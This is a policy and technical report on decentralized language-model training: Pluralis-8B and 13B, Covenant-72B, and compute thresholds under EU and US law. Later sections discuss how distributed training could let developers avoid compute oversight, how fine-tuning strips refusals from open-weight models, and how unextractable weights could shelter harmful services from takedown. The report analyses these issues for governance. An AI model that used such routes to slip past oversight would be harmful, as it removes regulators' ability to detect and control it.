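Anyone who met the published requirements could ask to join, but these were much stricter than Node0's. A contributor needed a GPU with 24 GB of memory (up from 16), 80 GB of system RAM (up from 32), a 200 Mbit/s connection and a latency of at most 80 ms. Pluralis measured latency to its own machines in North America and warned in its *Requirements* that people elsewhere would almost certainly fail the test. To show that the system works without datacenter hardware, Pluralis accepted only consumer and workstation GPUs, apart from one datacenter card, the L40S.

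Most people who tried to join never got in. The run allowed at most 60 contributors at a time and reached that limit within two days. Of 612 clients, counted by internet address, 208 were admitted, typically after hours of repeated requests. Over the whole run, 176 operators contributed 330 machines.

Even then, a new machine did not contribute to the model immediately. Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow* describes two waiting phases. For the first 400 steps, the machine received the averaged weights without processing any text. For the next 100, it processed batches to warm up its optimizer, but its weights still did not affect the average. At the run's usual speed, the two phases took nearly seven hours, so someone lending a gaming PC overnight would have contributed very little.

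Contributors may not have used many gaming PCs. The median contributor had a download speed of 703 Mbit/s and 504 GB of RAM, which is normal for a server but almost unheard of in a home computer. Pluralis' *Agora Client* showed beginners how to rent a cloud GPU and warned that "a residential-grade uplink is not enough". The cards were consumer GPUs, but many of them were probably in rented machines.

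Pluralis kept the most critical work for itself. It ran all of the first and last stages, on 8 and 16 machines respectively, and had 4 machines in each of the five middle stages. Its machines also computed all the averages, while contributors only sent their weights and received the results. A volunteer who dropped out could therefore no longer leave part of a stage unaveraged, as had happened in Node0.

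According to Pluralis' *Fault Tolerance*, a run fails only if a stage loses all its machines. Pluralis could therefore have ended this run at any time by switching off its own machines. It could also have continued the run without contributors, as it did for the first 5,000 steps, before the run opened to the public. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and depended on specific Pluralis machines.

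### How much the contributors supplied

The technical report gives enough detail to estimate the contributors' average share of the compute, which Pluralis did not publish. For steps 20,000 to 30,000, it lists the rated capacity of each stage in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). In the first and last stages, where every machine belonged to Pluralis, this is about 504 TFLOP/s per machine, the rating of an RTX PRO 6000. The estimate assumes that Pluralis used equally fast machines in the middle stages.

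| Part of the model | Pluralis machines | Total capacity (TFLOP/s) | Pluralis | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8 | 4,030 | 4,030 | 0 |
| Five middle stages | 20 | 27,658 | 10,080 | 17,578 |
| Last stage | 16 | 8,061 | 8,061 | 0 |
| Whole model | 44 | 39,749 | 22,171 | 17,578 |

On this assumption, contributors supplied about 44% of the capacity. That averages roughly 290 TFLOP/s for each of their 60 or so machines, which is plausible because an L40S is rated at 362 and many of the other cards were slower. If Pluralis used weaker machines in the middle stages, the contributors' share was higher.

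Contributors' share of the useful work was probably lower, because the middle stages had spare capacity. Those stages hold about 4.5 billion of the 8.6 billion parameters, so they account for about 53% of the arithmetic. Contributors had 64% of the capacity there. If they also did 64% of the work there, they did about a third of all the computation. The dashboard snapshot dates from around 19 May, when the run had barely opened to outsiders, so the 8% contributor share it shows is a poor guide to the following five weeks.

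Volunteers whom Pluralis had not selected did a third of the work, which is a real contribution. But the run was closer to a company's training cluster with a large volunteer extension than to a network that could train a model by itself.

### Whether larger models are easier to split

Pluralis's case for going further rests on a scaling argument. A stage with Lₛ layers of width d has about 12Lₛd² weights, so its arithmetic per token grows in proportion to Lₛd². The data crossing each boundary is only d numbers per token, divided by the compression factor c. Therefore

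arithmetic ÷ traffic ∝ Lₛd² ÷ (d/c) = Lₛdc

If the model's width doubles, traffic doubles but arithmetic quadruples, so a GPU of a given speed needs half the bandwidth to stay busy. This is the square-cube law of Ryabinin and colleagues with compression added. Latency also becomes easier to hide, because the delay stays the same while each computation takes longer. Each averaging round moves more data, but the time between rounds grows in proportion if the batch size and number of workers stay fixed.

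Avraham and colleagues add that compression might improve with model size. Their 1B model used 40 dimensions out of 2,048, and Pluralis-8B used about 51 out of 5,120. They rightly do not claim a scaling law from two models, since they chose the number of dimensions themselves. A wider model may tolerate stronger compression, but nobody can tell how well Pluralis-8B tolerated it without an uncompressed model to compare with.

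The arithmetic is sound, but memory limits how far volunteers can benefit from it. Llama's 405-billion-parameter model is 3.2 times as wide as Pluralis-8B and has 126 layers. With Agora's design, the weights and gradients of one such layer would take nearly 19 GB, leaving little room on a 24 GB card for anything else. Each contributor could hold only one layer, so the model would need more than a hundred stages. Every extra stage delays each batch further and adds another group of workers to keep supplied with machines.

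Adding more volunteers to each stage also has limits. The last stage was the bottleneck in Pluralis-8B, but Pluralis chose not to give it more machines because the additional copies would have drifted further apart, slowing learning more than the extra speed would have helped. Larger stages also take longer to download, which leaves newcomers further behind. The scaling argument shows that bandwidth should not stop larger runs, but these other problems might.

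### Pluralis-13B and direct routing

Pluralis-13B, the newest run on the company's list, tested changes meant to address some of these drawbacks. Pluralis calls it "a systems test". It processed 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026, fewer than five per parameter. The list doesn't include the run's loss, speed or number of participants.

Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes a system without the trainers that had relayed every activation in Node0 and Pluralis-8B. Workers in the first stage read the text themselves, and each worker sends its output directly to a worker in the next stage. Data therefore crosses the internet once between stages instead of twice, which should help most in models with many stages.

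Workers now also average 5% of their weights every 5 steps instead of every 20. In the Pluralis-8B run, the copies of a stage had drifted apart between averaging rounds slightly more than their shared average had moved, and Avraham and colleagues suggested that more frequent averaging might help.

Coordination, however, became more centralized. In Pluralis-8B, lookups in the distributed hash tables became about ten times slower on Pluralis's own machines when contributors joined. Pluralis has replaced those tables with a central Metadata Store on its servers. The store handles no weights or text, but workers need it to find their neighbors. Pluralis's *Overview* describes protection against malicious participants as "not yet implemented".

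### Covenant-72B and SPES

The largest public run of this kind used data parallelism. Templar's *Checkpoint One* reports that Covenant-72B started on 12 September 2025, the same month as Node0, with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. It finished with about 1.1 trillion, which by the standard rule is roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 15 times the compute of Pluralis-8B. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, rates its performance as on par with LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2023. That is well behind the frontier, but Pluralis has published no comparable result, so the quality of its model is harder to judge.

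The drawback of Covenant-72B is that each participant must hold and train the entire model. The weights alone take 288 GB in 32-bit numbers, and gradients and AdamW's running averages bring the total to about 1.15 TB, though lower precision can reduce this. Joining requires a server with several datacenter GPUs. A Pluralis-8B contributor held one middle stage, which needs about 15 GB by the same count, half of it in ordinary RAM. Covenant-72B is therefore much better evidence that an open run can produce a large, usable model, but Pluralis-8B is better evidence that people with a single GPU can take part in one.

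*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes SPES, a method that lowers the memory requirement without a pipeline. It trains mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel subnetworks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. Each machine trains some of the experts and periodically synchronizes with the other machines, so it needs no gradients or optimizer state for the experts it doesn't train. SPES avoids sending activations across the internet for every batch, which was the first problem Pluralis had to solve, but it works only for mixture-of-experts models.

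## What decentralized training means for compute rules and open-weight models

Several AI laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. These laws are based on the assumption that a large run needs a large datacenter, which runs like Node0 weaken. Pluralis's approach also complicates the debate over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The company invites the public to train its models, but in the long term it plans to make it impossible for anyone to download the trained weights.

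### Why regulators count compute

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, so regulators use compute as a rough proxy for capability. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), citing earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, lists four properties that make compute practical to regulate. It is detectable because a frontier datacenter uses too much power to hide, excludable because a government can stop a buyer from getting chips, and quantifiable because officials can count chips and operations. Its supply chain is also concentrated, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Regulators also need an identifiable developer to hold responsible.

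Node0 mainly makes training harder to detect. A volunteer's machine looks much like any other gaming PC or rented server, and no single site uses an unusual amount of power.

The other assumptions held up. Every Node0 worker needed an Nvidia GPU, so the run depended on the same chip industry as other training runs. Splitting the work doesn't reduce it, and because Pluralis-8B trained at 63% of a datacenter's efficiency, it needed more computing capacity than a centralized run. Pluralis measured that run's total compute itself, and it was clear who was in charge. A mass volunteer run is also hard to keep secret, because it has to advertise to recruit strangers. Vance-Law and Bligen reach a compatible conclusion in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), a report for the Decentralization Research Center. They find working alternatives to concentrated AI everywhere except in chip manufacturing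 and frontier-scale training.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, recommend separating two terms that policy debates often confuse. They call training "distributed" if one organization coordinates it across several distant sites, and "decentralized" if a community supplies the machines and there is no central coordinator. Large AI companies already use distributed training, partly because it is difficult to find enough power in one place. Pluralis's runs fall in between, since volunteers supply many of the machines but a company coordinates the training. Having a company as coordinator makes these runs much easier to regulate than a network without one.

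### Where the runs fall under current rules

The main legal thresholds are far above anything Pluralis has trained. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

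The EU also has a lower threshold. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats training compute of 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model generating text, images or video is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have duties such as publishing a summary of the training data.

The table shows how many times more compute each run would have needed to reach these marks.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | To reach 10²³ | To reach 10²⁵ | To reach 10²⁶ |
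|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 60× | 6,000× | 60,000× |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | 3.2× | 325× | 3,250× |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | already above | 21× | 210× |

Some proposals set much lower thresholds. Rahman describes a draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues that would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it between 10²² and 10²⁴. Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B would both fall in the monitored range.

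### What it would take to reach 10²⁵ FLOP

Training Pluralis-8B took about 104 machines at a time for 40 days, 44 of them Pluralis's own. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 40 days would take 325 times as many machines, or about 34,000, if each stayed as productive. Reaching it in a year would take about 3,700. About 8,500 H100s in a datacenter could do it in 40 days.

Efficiency would probably fall, because adding machines means adding copies of each stage. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ FLOP suits a model of about 290 billion parameters. If that model had 100 stages, 34,000 machines would hold 340 copies of each stage, compared with about 16 in Pluralis-8B. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that convergence limits the number of copies regardless of the model's size.

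Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, with the data-parallel method DiLoCo, going from one copy to eight does roughly as much harm as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 copies would need about six times the compute of a centralized run. By the same rule, going from 16 copies to 340 would require 1.8 times the compute, raising the number of machines from 34,000 to about 60,000. Nobody has tested whether Agora's averaging follows this rule, so the real penalty could be quite different.

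Finding the machines might be harder still. Only 612 clients tried to join Pluralis-8B over the whole run, and most other GPUs are in datacenters or belong to people who have never heard of the project. The organizers of a run with tens of thousands of machines would probably have to pay contributors.

### How soon this could matter

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Compute for decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that developers of decentralized training can gather enough machines to do so this decade.

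To see how large such networks might become, Epoch AI looked at earlier projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, a 100-day run would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to cross the EU's higher threshold. But Folding@home's computers worked on separate simulations, whereas machines training one model have to exchange data constantly. Kryś and colleagues also warn against converting Folding@home's total directly into AI training. Bitcoin, a more ambitious comparison, attracted about $30 billion of infrastructure investment by paying people. Epoch AI estimates that the same sum could pay for a datacenter capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP run.

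The 2026 results don't clearly continue the 20-fold trend. Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs of 2025 between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Covenant-72B, which finished in 2026, falls within the same range. One year is too short to show that growth has stalled, but the lack of a clear increase is a reason not to extrapolate the trend confidently.

Brukhman (2026) is much more optimistic in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, published by Fair Observer. He describes independent contributors "training frontier-scale models" and closing the gap faster than either the US or China. Brukhman is the founder and CEO of CoinFund, which has backed Pluralis since 2024 (Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma, *Our Investment in Pluralis*). His claim about frontier scale is wrong for the runs described here, since even Covenant-72B was roughly a thousand times smaller than Grok 4.

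Kryś and colleagues give another reason to expect the gap to persist. Large companies can adopt any technique that improves decentralized training, and they will still have more chips and faster memory. The researchers expect export controls on chips to remain useful for the same reason.

However, decentralized training could reach the EU's higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP while remaining far behind the best models. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach it. Decentralized runs would close that gap in about one year at their historical growth rate, or two years at the slower frontier rate. If regulators want to watch the most capable models, they can raise the threshold as the frontier moves. But if they think any model above 10²⁵ FLOP is dangerous, the lag behind the frontier only delays when decentralized runs produce one.

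*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also discusses Mueller's more radical objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of computing infrastructure. This seems too strong, because a rule for the largest runs can leave out most of the world's computers as long as those runs still need large numbers of specialized chips.

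A well-funded company is probably a more immediate concern than a volunteer network. Rahman concludes that such a company could use distributed training to avoid oversight under current and proposed rules. That conclusion doesn't apply directly to Pluralis, which relies on machines it doesn't own and has to recruit volunteers publicly.

### Rules that don't depend on large datacenters

Rahman's remedies include whistleblower protection, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and mandatory registration of computing clusters above a certain speed or memory size. These would work best against an organization that buys thousands of datacenter chips, but would do little about Node0, whose volunteers could use ordinary gaming cards.

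For runs like Pluralis's, the organizer is a better target for regulation. Pluralis chose the model and the data, and its Authorizer controlled which machines could join. The Authorizer's credentials were short-lived, so Pluralis could remove a participant by refusing to renew them. A law that required the organizer to report the run, test the model or exclude certain participants would therefore have been enforceable. But Avraham and colleagues say they eventually want a protocol that needs no central orchestration, and such a law would become harder to enforce as they approached that goal.

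Regulators could also focus on how people use a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on that use and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15. The methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited technical ability, and none is adequate against a determined state. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) removes the controls built into the model itself, though controls on the platform that serves it can survive. Deployment rules are therefore weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune and run on their own hardware.

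### The "third path" between open and closed models

With open participation, outsiders can help train a model; with open code, they can read and reuse the software; and with open weights, they can download and run the trained model. Meta's Llama models have open weights, but outsiders could not help train them. Node0 had open participation and open code, and Pluralis also published Agora's code. The technical report on Pluralis-8B opens with links to the code and the dashboard, but not to the weights.

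In *A Third Path*, Pluralis founder Alexander Long argues that today's open-weight models depend on rich companies choosing to give them away. He doesn't think volunteers can replace those companies, since "volunteer computation will never reach the scale required". He thinks contributors must be paid, and sees no way to do that if anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere for less. He proposes letting anyone help train a model without any participant ever obtaining all the weights. People would pay to use the model through the network, and contributors would own shares in it.

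Long's approach is a coherent answer to the funding problem, but it gives up the feature that makes open-weight models useful to many people. People who download an open-weight model can run it privately, modify it and keep it permanently. Under Long's approach, users would depend on the network to keep running and would be subject to its prices and rules.

### Unextractable Protocol Models

Splitting a model doesn't by itself keep the weights secret. A participant could leave and rejoin repeatedly, copying a different stage each time, until they had the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the weights at regular intervals so that stages copied at different times don't work together.

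Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its activations X by a weight matrix A, and the next stage begins by multiplying by B. The system picks a random invertible matrix M and uses the fact that

XAB = X(AM)(M⁻¹B)

The first stage replaces A with AM, the second replaces B with M⁻¹B, and both delete M. The model's output stays the same.

The idea also works with single numbers. Suppose A = 2 and B = 3, which together multiply the input by 6. With M = 5, the stages store 10 and 0.6, whose product is still 6. A second change with M = 4 makes them 40 and 0.15, which also multiply to 6. But someone who copied the first stage before the second change and the second stage after it has 10 and 0.15, which multiply to 1.5. They would need the deleted matrices to repair the mismatch. New machines wait for two changes before joining, so that nobody can collect stages from consecutive intervals and connect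 them with the one matrix they know.

In a transformer, the activations also bypass each layer and rejoin its output, so each stage's weights depend on the random matrices at both of its ends. A thief therefore needs every stage from almost the same moment. Let p be the thief's share of all machines, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of intervals. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a full set as follows:

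- without the changes, about (pRT)ˢ
- with them, about (T − 2)(3pR)ˢ

Waiting longer improves the thief's chances at every stage in the first formula, but it helps much less in the second because T appears only once. Both formulas are approximations for a thief with few machines. The method doesn't protect against someone who has a machine in every stage at once, which is relatively easy to achieve when a model has only seven stages, like Pluralis-8B.

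Long and colleagues tested the method on two existing models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. In 32-bit precision, perplexity moved by less than 0.01 after 10,000 changes. At lower precision, rounding errors eventually ruined the models unless the system kept a high-precision copy on disk. A change every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time and 10% to GPU memory use. In separate training tests on GPT-2-style models, the loss stayed within 0.01 of normal training when M was a pure rotation or reflection.

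They also simulated a theft by combining layers of the 1-billion-parameter model from different intervals. The combined model's perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as a randomly initialized one. Fine-tuning it back to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to train a model to that level from scratch, so stealing the pieces would save a rival at most 40%. This is encouraging for contributors who want to be paid, but a rival could still train a new model on the paid service's outputs.

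Each of these tests ran on a single machine. The training experiments used the Muon optimizer, whereas Pluralis-8B used AdamW, which scales each weight separately and so treats a rotated model differently from an unrotated one. The settings Avraham and colleagues list for Pluralis-8B include no such changes to the weights. Unextractable models could plausibly be added to Agora, but Pluralis hasn't shown them in a public run.

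### Who held Pluralis-8B

Pluralis held the entire model throughout the run, because its machines together covered every stage. Avraham and colleagues write that in Agora "no single party ever possesses the full weights", but this was true only of the contributors. Pluralis's machines also saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps, so it could have combined those files and run, sold or published the model without asking anyone.

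Contributors received a score and a rank on the dashboard, but the technical design gave them no control over what happened to the weights. For the claim to be true of everyone, including Pluralis, the company would have to give up its position in every stage and its complete set of checkpoints. Both also made the run easy to recover after a failure.

### Audit, safeguards and responsibility

Long wrote in 2025 that his approach offers "far stronger auditability, interoperability, and transparency" than publishing the final weights. The public can inspect more of the training process, including the code, the data and the loss as the run proceeds. But he and his colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that unextractable weights prevent outsiders from inspecting or disabling a model, which hinders safety evaluations. Researchers could still study how the model answers questions, but not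 what happens inside it. Long and his colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together and publish continuous measurements, which would require outsiders to trust that group.

The method should make a model's safeguards harder to remove than those of an open-weight model. Anyone with an open-weight model can fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and its developer can't stop them. If users don't have the weights, they can't do this privately. This is an inference from the design, and it assumes that someone added good safeguards and that the people running the network don't vote to remove them.

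Withdrawing a harmful model could become easier or harder. Developers cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas Pluralis could have taken Pluralis-8B offline on its own. In a network without such an operator, the model would go offline only if enough participants left that some stage lost all its copies, and those who profit from the model would have a reason to stay. Long and colleagues warn that their method could help people host harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". Kryś and colleagues note that developers of decentralized AI, including Long, have recognized this lack of an off switch but have no clear solution.

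The EU's legal duties fall on a model's provider, broadly whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. If Pluralis offered Pluralis-8B to the public, it would almost certainly be the provider. A contributor who held a few middle layers probably wouldn't be, because they couldn't test the complete model or decide how people used it. The provider would be less obvious under Long's plan, where one person might propose a model, thousands might train and own it, and others might run it for paying users. A law could still hold the person who started the run responsible, but if the network kept going without them, they might be unable to obey an order to change the model or shut it down.
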